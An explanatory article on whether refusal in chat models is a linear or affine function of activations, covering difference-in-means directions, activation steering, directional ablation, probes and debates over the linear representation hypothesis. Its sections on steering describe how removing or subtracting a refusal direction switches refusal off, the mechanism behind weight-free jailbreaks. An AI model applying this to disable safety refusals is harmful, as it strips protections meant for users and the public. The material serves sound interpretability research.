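# Linear and Affine Representations of Model Behaviours: The Case of Refusal

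## Activations, directions and the difference between linear and affine

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, try to find out what those numbers represent. A popular answer is that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and the further a list lies along that direction, the more of the concept it represents. Refusal, a chat model's habit of turning down harmful requests, became a standard test of this idea after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that they could switch refusal off or on in 13 open chat models using one direction.

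Measuring how much refusal a given list of numbers contains requires a starting point as well as a direction. Most work has used the point where every number is zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argued that nothing justifies this choice and that a better starting point gives better control over refusal. The dispute is over whether refusal is a linear function of the model's internal numbers or an affine one, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

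### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector here is just a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component, which works on each token's vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector that is already there:

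new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the model's vector at one layer and one token.

According to Elhage and colleagues, these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 100-token prompt yields 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

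After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the entire prompt. Researchers who want to know whether a model is about to refuse therefore tend to read its activations at or near that position, just before the reply begins.

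The additive design also explains why researchers talk about directions and rarely about single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate of an activation, such as the 17th, to mean anything. But a rotation keeps the zero vector in place, so this argument doesn't settle whether the zero vector means anything.

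### Why chat models refuse

Developers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant through further training, called fine-tuning. According to Arditi and colleagues, deployed models go through several rounds of fine-tuning to make them both helpful and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, so developers train the model to decline. Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of the models Marshall and colleagues tested, will list five things to keep in mind when changing career but refuses a request to create a botnet for attacking websites.

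Attackers look for prompts or modifications, called jailbreaks, that get a model trained to refuse harmful requests to comply with them. The model may also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Anyone who wants to correct either fault by changing the model's internals needs a way to find and measure refusal in its activations.

### Directions, projections and the difference in means

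A direction is a vector r that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. To find out how far an activation v extends along r, one computes the dot product r · v (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and divides it by the squared length of r:

s(v) = (r · v) / ‖r‖²

The number s(v) says how many copies of r the activation contains. Multiplying r by it gives the projection of v onto r, which is the part of v that lies along the direction:

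proj_r(v) = s(v) r

The remainder, v − proj_r(v), is perpendicular to r. Any activation therefore splits into a part parallel to r and a part perpendicular to it.

The usual way to find r is the difference in means. One runs the model on examples with the behaviour and on examples without it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

r = m₊ − m₋

For refusal, m₊ is typically the mean activation on harmful requests and m₋ the mean on harmless ones. Averaging tends to cancel features that vary at random within each group. Careful pairing of prompts helps more. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so that the topic and wording cancel. The length of r is the distance between the two means, which makes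 it a natural unit. Adding r once to the mean harmless activation gives the mean harmful one.

The difference in means, r, sets the direction and the unit of measurement but not the zero point, as a made-up example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the harmless mean is (2, 6) and the harmful mean is (5, 10). Then r = (3, 4) and ‖r‖² = 25. The harmless mean scores 30/25 = 1.2 and the harmful mean scores 55/25 = 2.2. They differ by exactly 1, as they must, but the average harmless request has 1.2 units of "refusal" even though the model has no reason to refuse it. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves r unchanged but can shift both scores by any amount, as long as they remain 1 apart.

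### Linear and affine functions

In the strict sense used in linear algebra, a linear function of a vector is a weighted sum of its coordinates and nothing else:

f(v) = w · v

Feed it the zero vector and the result is always zero; double the input and the output doubles. An affine function adds a constant term:

f(v) = w · v + b

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, define an affine function as a linear function plus a constant. Linear functions are therefore a special case of affine ones. By this definition, y = mx + b is linear only when b is zero, though school textbooks call it linear for any b because its graph is a straight line.

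Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a familiar affine function. The exact formula, as NIST's *SI Units* gives it, is

°F = 1.8 × °C + 32

The factor 1.8 converts temperature differences, so a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F whatever the starting temperature. The constant 32 accounts for the different zero points, since water freezes at 0 °C and 32 °F. Neither zero means that there is no heat, so 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Ratios are meaningful in kelvin because zero on that scale is absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature.

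The question about refusal is which kind of zero the zero vector is. If it resembles 0 K, a score of zero along r really does mean no refusal, and the linear function s(v) measures the right thing. If it resembles 0 °F, the score has an arbitrary zero and needs correcting. The correction is to choose a reference point v₀, an activation at which the behaviour has some known standard level, and to measure from there:

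s₀(v) = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖² = s(v) − s(v₀)

The term s(v₀) is the offset, the position of the reference point v₀ along the direction r. Subtracting it makes the score an affine function of v. Moving v₀ perpendicular to r does not change the score. In the two-coordinate example, taking the harmless mean as the reference point gives an offset of 1.2, and the two means then score 0 and 1.

Marshall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the zero vector is a meaningful default. Typical activations often lie far from it, and most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree. Both are reasons to expect an offset, but experiments are needed to show whether allowing for one improves control over refusal.

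### Steering and detection

Researchers use directions for steering and detection. Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. *OPIUM* (2026) notes that this leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Detection only reads the activations, for instance to flag a request that the model represents as harmful.

The simplest form of steering is activation addition, which adds the same multiple of a direction to every activation:

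v' = v + a r

The number a sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version that took its vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery and colleagues, averages over many pairs instead, so it is activation addition with the difference in means as r.

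One of their examples tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its opinion. With a multiplier of a = 2 on the sycophancy vector, the model called this a great idea. With a = −2, it answered that desserts are high in sugar and fat and that it could not recommend such a diet. Steering also changed how often the model refused. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 after they added the refusal vector and 0.56 after they subtracted it. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form writing worse, so they kept the multipliers within a small range.

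Directional ablation removes an activation's whole component along the direction:

v' = v − proj_r(v)

Of the two operations, only ablation depends on the zero point. Activation addition raises the score by a wherever zero is, so an activation that was already high ends up higher still, and one that was low may remain fairly low. Ablation sets every activation's score to s = 0, which assumes that the zero vector is the right place to measure from. In the two-coordinate example, it moves both means to (−1.6, 1.2). That point is 1.2 units below the harmless average, further from it than the harmful average is. If zero on this scale is arbitrary, like 0 °F, ablation has pushed the activation past an ordinary harmless state, into a region that the model's ordinary activations may seldom reach. Affine concept editing (ACE), the method that Marshall and colleagues propose, instead sets the component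 to a value measured from a reference point.

For detection the standard tool is the linear probe, a classifier that scores a weighted sum of activation coordinates. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained such classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. For a yes-or-no question, the probe computes

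w · v + b

and answers yes when the result is above zero. The constant b sets the threshold. Despite the name, then, a linear probe is usually an affine function, and researchers who use one have already allowed for an offset, whether or not they think of it that way. The same goes for a recent attempt to pin down what "linearly represented" should mean: Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, include a constant term in their definition.

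Lee and colleagues also warn that a probe can show that an activation contains information about a concept, but the model may not use that information to produce its output. Showing that it does requires an intervention such as steering.

### How "one direction through the origin" can fail

The simplest geometric picture of refusal is a straight line through the zero vector, where position along the line gives the amount of refusal. This picture can be wrong about the offset (the line may not pass through zero), the dimension (refusal may need more than one direction) or the curvature (refusal may follow a curve), and an error in one does not imply an error in the others.

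The offset is wrong if refusal is zero at some point on the line other than the zero vector's position. There is still a single direction and the structure is still straight, so adding a constant corrects the error. This is the failure Marshall and colleagues allege.

A single number cannot capture refusal if refusal involves several directions. For example, a model might represent whether a request is illegal and whether it is merely offensive along different directions, and refuse on either ground. Adding a constant would not help, because the score would still ignore the other directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of refusal directions.

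If the levels of a behaviour lie along a straight line, the point halfway between two of them is also a level, but if the line is curved, that point may not be on it. The best-known examples of curved representations come from other concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) shows that GPT-2 small, an early language model, arranges the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. The average of all seven days lies near the middle of the circle, which does not correspond to any day.

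Researchers have often treated these questions as one, partly because "linear" has several meanings. The paper on circular representations of days started a debate about whether the features it found were non-linear or only multidimensional, and a later version has the narrower title *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that an earlier definition from his own group had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers the second claim much deeper, because most interpretability methods would need little change if some features turned out to be multidimensional. He mentions the offset only in passing, noting that a bias can shift the zero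 point for all features.

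## What the linear representation hypothesis claims, and where a constant term enters

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers often meant different things by it. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) described the hypothesis as folk wisdom and said he had soon given up trying to decide whether it was true and started trying to understand what it meant. Some current versions allow a constant term and others don't, so whether an affine account of refusal contradicts the hypothesis depends on the version.

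### Features as directions

The phrase took off after Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. They write the activation h as a sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, because only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect that networks will tend to use this format because a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

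The sum has no constant term, so h is the zero vector when every strength is zero. On this account, zero means that nothing is present, like 0 K.

A constant does appear when their small test networks read the features back. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The constant b helps with superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, a network with five features and only two dimensions arranged the five directions like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so if they have length one, a feature at full strength also registers as about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A constant of −0.31 removes these false readings but also lowers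 the true reading to 0.69.

Some later work puts a constant on the storing side too. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write the activation as

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

and credit the formula to Elhage and colleagues, whose own sum has no b. The difference matters for refusal. With the constant, an activation with no features present equals b. Suppose r is the direction for refusal and every other feature direction is perpendicular to it. Then the score along r is s(h) = s(b) + x_r, and the amount of refusal is

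x_r = s(h) − s(b)

This is an affine function of the activation, with s(b) as the offset.

### All features, or some of them

Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, distinguished a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them this way. He thought that considerable evidence supported the weak version and that the strong one was much more speculative. He later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He also admitted that he may have worded the weak version too strongly, since the evidence he had in mind was that one can often find examples of networks using a linear direction for something.

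Neither version mentions a constant, and it is unclear whether a line that misses the zero vector would count as a linear direction. If it doesn't, a single affine behaviour is enough to refute the strong version. This matters little, because circular representations of days and months had already cast doubt on that version. An affine behaviour wouldn't refute the weak version in either case. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is too hard to refute, since a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the "some".

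### Subspaces, measurements and interventions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three notions of linear representation in the literature and tried to connect them:

- In the subspace version, the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and the same holds for every such pair.
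- In the measurement version, a linear probe can read off the probability of the concept.
- In the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

Their mathematics concerns the model's last step, where it turns its final activation λ into probabilities. Each token y has a vector γ(y) of its own, called its unembedding, and the model computes

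P(y | text) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

Suppose the next word is bound to be either "king" or "queen". Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The result is a weighted sum of the coordinates of λ with no constant term, so the measurement version, in the form that Park and colleagues proved, is strictly linear. The zero vector means that the two words are equally likely, which is different from the concept being absent. If one word began a refusal and the other began a helpful answer, equal probability would be a poor definition of "no refusal".

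The subspace and intervention versions need no constant term because they involve only differences. Adding the same vector to γ(king) and γ(queen) leaves the difference between them unchanged, and a steering vector changes λ by the same amount whatever its initial value.

Park and colleagues also show that the choice of zero is arbitrary in the space of unembeddings but not in the space of activations. Adding one vector β to every unembedding raises every token's score by λ · β. The rise is the same for all tokens, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Adding a vector t to every final activation raises the score of token y by t · γ(y), which varies from token to token, so the probabilities change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise subtracts a constant vector from the unembeddings but not from the activations.

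At the last layer, this argument seems to count against the affine account, which holds that nothing justifies measuring from the zero vector. The argument works only there, and Lee and colleagues point out that using it to support claims about earlier layers goes beyond what Park and colleagues proved. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. A study that Lee and colleagues cite found that probing and steering for several behaviours, including refusal, worked best at layer 15 of 28.

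The word-pair approach is also limited because many concepts have no natural opposite to swap in. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to such concepts, for example whether the output is about an animal, by representing them as vectors instead of directions alone.

### The causal inner product and its critics

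Projecting one vector onto another, or calling two directions perpendicular, requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that fixes lengths and angles. The dot product is the default, but Park and colleagues argue that training gives no reason to prefer it. Multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of its inverse, leaves all the products λ · γ(y) unchanged. The model's probabilities therefore stay the same, but the angles between directions can change.

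The inner product can be chosen based on what the concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once. A causal inner product makes the directions for any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

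Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product converts each concept's measuring vector into its steering vector. These two vectors can differ. Suppose that the final activation has two coordinates and that the measuring vectors are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both scores by 1, whereas adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. So (1, −1) is the right vector for steering gender, even though (1, 0) is the right one for measuring it.

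Park and colleagues estimate this inner product from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. The estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept tells you little about a separable one. Covariance measures spread around the mean, so adding a constant to every unembedding does not change the estimate.

Critics doubt that finding perpendicular directions shows much. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for activations of 4,096 numbers, so almost any two are nearly perpendicular. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024) reported finding the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including places where it should not occur. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, called the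 results on categories and hierarchies "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". In practice, one applies the causal inner product by whitening the unembeddings, which evens out their spread in every direction. As a control, Golechha and colleagues whitened random, untrained unembeddings and found the same geometry.

The control undermines orthogonality as evidence that a model has learned conceptual structure. Yao and colleagues accept that near-orthogonality is not a unique sign of such structure. They reply that Park and colleagues at least stated their inner product, which turns the dispute into a precise question about which inner product supports the claim. The objection doesn't affect the king-and-queen formula, which needs no inner product between concepts. But refusal research also depends on a choice of inner product, because the projection used to remove a refusal direction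 relies on the ordinary dot product.

### A definition that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues think that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They would replace it with a claim about one model, one location in the model (such as a layer), one feature and one distribution of inputs. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some W and b exist for which

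W emb(x) + b

predicts the feature with an average error no greater than a stated tolerance. Here emb(x) is the activation for the input x. One could claim, for example, that a certain model's 15th layer represents whether a request is harmful, on a certain set of prompts, with at most 5% of the predictions wrong. Such a claim can fail, and redefining "some features" will not save it. The choice of feature can decide the outcome: in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes struggled to tell black pieces from white but easily told the player's own pieces from the opponent's.

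All this concerns what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation. The claim that a model uses the representation is separate and needs support from an intervention.

The survey's definition of a linear representation allows the constant term that probes usually include, whereas the measurement version by Park and colleagues has no constant. An affine representation of refusal therefore counts as linear under the survey's definition. Even so, the survey lists the paper by Marshall and colleagues among critical discussions of the hypothesis's limitations.

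However, a probe's constant can differ from the offset. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the two means scored 1.2 and 2.2, so a classifier would put its threshold about halfway, at 1.7, whereas the offset was 1.2. Even if its constant fits well, a probe may not show where refusal begins. The affine account of refusal makes a prediction about use, and researchers must specify the intervention themselves because the definition does not.

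### Storing a feature and reading it back

Elhage and colleagues presented easy reading of features as a benefit of storing them linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, treat linear storage and easy reading as separate assumptions. The first, linear representation, is that the activation is the same sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that every feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's strength, up to a small error.

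Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m possible features if at most k are active at once. If the features are stored linearly but can be read back by any method, known results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. When the reading must also be linear, they prove that k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to constant factors. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the unrestricted case and roughly quadruples them in the linear one. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the hypothesis does not limit a model to a few thousand concepts.

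Neither assumption includes a constant. Garg and colleagues show that, for features that are either on or off, giving each probe a constant and an increasing activation function does not change how capacity grows. In the pentagon, a constant removed some of the noise, but adding one does not avoid the k² requirement.

Their results on geometry are more relevant to steering, because they show that a feature's storage vector and probe vector can be almost perpendicular while the storage vectors of different features all point in nearly the same direction. One such case starts with many nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature. A large multiple of one shared vector is added to every storage vector, and a large multiple of another, nearly perpendicular to the first, is added to every probe vector. Reading still works, because it only requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular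 to the storage vectors of the other features. If all the vectors have length close to one and the reading error is small, storage and probe vectors must nearly coincide, which rules out these arrangements. No one has shown that real models are arranged this way, but the possibility means that a probe that detects refusal perfectly might make a poor steering vector.

### What survives a change of coordinates

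Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking when two sets of activations count as the same representation. They argue that what the hypothesis claims depends on the answer. Their argument uses group theory, but the two-coordinate example is enough to show the idea.

If the harmless mean is (2, 6) and the harmful mean is (5, 10), their difference is r = (3, 4). A probe with weights (3, 4) gives the two means weighted sums of 30 and 55, so it might use a constant of −42.5 to put its boundary halfway between them.

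Shifting every activation by (10, 0) leaves the difference in means unchanged but raises the weighted sums to 60 and 85. The probe's outputs stay the same if its constant changes from −42.5 to −72.5. A probe without a constant has no term to offset the shift.

Next, go back to the original activations and double the second coordinate instead. The means become (2, 12) and (5, 20), so the difference in means is now (3, 8). The probe has to change the other way. Its weights become (3, 2), which again give 30 and 55. The steering vector and the probe started out identical and are now about 36° apart. In general, if every activation h becomes Ah + t, then

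- a difference in means r becomes Ar;
- a probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw;
- its constant b becomes b − (A⁻ᵀw) · t.

Yao and colleagues object to treating a steering vector and a probe as the same kind of thing just because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Anyone who measures the cosine between the two, or steers with a probe's weights, implicitly assumes an inner product that relates them.

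Yao and colleagues find a related slip in the 2024 refusal study by Arditi and colleagues, which computed a difference in means and used it in two ways. To induce refusal, the study added the vector to activations at its original length, so the vector was a displacement and its length affected the result. To suppress refusal, it rescaled the vector to length one and projected it out, so only the line along which the vector points mattered. Yao and colleagues regard both operations as valid, but they object that the study reported the two results as evidence for a single refusal direction. They argue that the operations use different mathematical objects and that the joint conclusion is stronger than either supports alone. Their criticism concerns length and direction and would apply even if the zero vector were exactly the right reference point, so it differs from the one Marshall and colleagues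 make.

A fair objection is that a trained model has one particular set of weights, and nobody is going to stretch its activations. Yao and colleagues grant that the geometry of those weights is a fact about them, but say researchers should show that it is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. Someone who only wants to steer one chat model may need only the geometry of that model's weights.

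### Does an offset refute the hypothesis?

| Version | Constant term | If refusal is affine |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of directions (Elhage and colleagues; Garg and colleagues) | None when storing | Conflict, unless one adds a constant feature |
| Strong and weak (Smith) | Not mentioned | Conflict only with the strong version, and only if directions must start at zero |
| Subspace and intervention (Park and colleagues) | Cancels out | No conflict |
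| Measurement (Park and colleagues) | None | Conflict only if one extends it beyond the last layer |
| Prediction by W emb(x) + b (Lee and colleagues) | Allowed | No conflict |

The constant term b conflicts most clearly with the version of the hypothesis that writes an activation as a sum of feature vectors with no constant. This is easy to repair by treating b as a feature that is always on with strength 1, since such a feature adds the same vector to every activation. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. An offset is therefore better understood as clarifying the hypothesis than as refuting it. Chris Olah's remark that a bias can shift the zero point for all features suggests that at least some of the hypothesis's proponents would agree.

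The constant term matters in practice even if it only clarifies the linear representation hypothesis. If the always-on feature has a component along the refusal direction, directional ablation removes that component along with the refusal. This popular method would then be using the wrong reference point, although the hypothesis it is built on could still hold. A reference point that changed from prompt to prompt would be much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, since no constant vector could represent such a point.

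## Evidence on linear representation across concepts

Researchers have found linear directions for many concepts, from the contents of a game board to the truth of a sentence. They have also found a few concepts that clearly don't fit this pattern. Very few of these studies were designed to test whether the zero vector is the right reference point. Several nonetheless include a constant term or measure from a mean, usually without comment.

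### Mine and yours on an Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture each other's discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its input never included the board, but non-linear probes could recover the board position from its activations with high accuracy. Linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

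Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but asked whether the disc on a square belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white.

| Probe | Classes | Range of accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
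| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The colour of a disc depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered moves. A direction that measures "mine" therefore corresponds to black half the time and white the other half. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the colour, but a non-linear probe can combine them to recover it.

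To check that the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to its activations in 1,000 game positions, for example to push a square from "yours" to "mine". They compared the moves it predicted with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The earlier non-linear method, which needs several rounds of optimisation per edit, averaged 0.12 errors.

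A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural because the law of gravity uses the square. This reasoning is risky because a defender of the linear representation hypothesis can always propose another feature. In the Othello case, the new feature also passed an intervention test, so it is more than a convenient relabelling.

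Nanda and colleagues write their Othello probe without a constant term. An always-on feature would act as one by adding the same amount to every score, so the omission isn't evidence for the zero vector as a reference point.

### Truth, sentiment, space and time

Lee and colleagues list similar findings for language models. Tigges and colleagues found a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and in the 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia models. Nguyen and Leng found linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The location of a place fits the one-dimensional picture even though it takes two numbers, because latitude and longitude can each have their own direction.

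More recently, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for a linear representation of truth in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They asked it yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded its middle-layer activations. One of their methods looks for a direction along which answers are consistent, without using labels for which answers are right. In 70 of 100 runs, the direction it found classified at least 90% of the held-out general questions correctly.

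Searches for directions sometimes fail. Lee and colleagues report that Park and colleagues found directions in Llama 2 7B for gender, translation and country–capital pairs, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts.

### How often the training data mention a fact

Some relations may have a linear representation because they appear often in the model's training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this on about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. They compared the fully trained 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with two OLMo models at several stages of training.

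For each relation they tried to replace much of the model's computation with one simple map. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns an activation s at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer into a final activation o that produces "trumpet". The map approximates this as

o ≈ W s + b

They computed W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. Researchers call such a map a linear relational embedding, although the constant b makes it affine. The formula comes from approximating the model near an example subject s₁:

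F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + W (s − s₁)

Each subject is thus measured from another subject, not from the zero vector, before the eight approximations are averaged.

Merullo and colleagues then used the map to edit the activation for one subject, aiming to make the model give another subject's answer, for example "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The success rate, which they call causality, had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training data. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. The stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made little difference.

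The link between frequency and linearity is strong enough that the linearity of a term's relation can be used to estimate how often the term appeared in training. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression on OLMo to do this. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy.

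But a model can know a fact without representing the relation linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained a model with different frequencies.

### Days and months on a circle

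The best-known exceptions are days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) count a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently (as latitude and longitude might) or parts that never occur together. The circular representations of days and months scored well on approximate versions of this test.

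Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly even though its activations also contain a circle, so a model can have the circle and still get most of the questions wrong.

In the two larger models, they moved the activation at the day's name to a different day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as inserting the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

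The weekday circle can't be represented in one dimension, because no single direction can arrange seven days in a cycle. The representation is still linear in several dimensions, since the circle lies in a plane and two linear probes can recover the cosine and sine of the angle. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. Their intervention also used the mean as its reference point instead of the zero vector, as affine concept editing can.

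*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out dates by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, and disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

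This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day that went into the calculation. The model uses the circle to store the input, not to do the arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the name of the day in every layer they examined. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

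Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether the arcs between the days represent anything. If the circle represented time continuously, late Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases about the weather moved it by similar amounts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to form a ring.

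Gupta and colleagues also found that, in ordinary web text, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. They then swapped the day in each excerpt for each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together, so the centre of the ring differed from one context to the next. This need not contradict the account of activations as sums of directions, since any feature of the context whose direction is not perpendicular to the weekday plane would shift the ring. But because the shift varies with context, no single constant offset can correct for it.

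### Helices and onions

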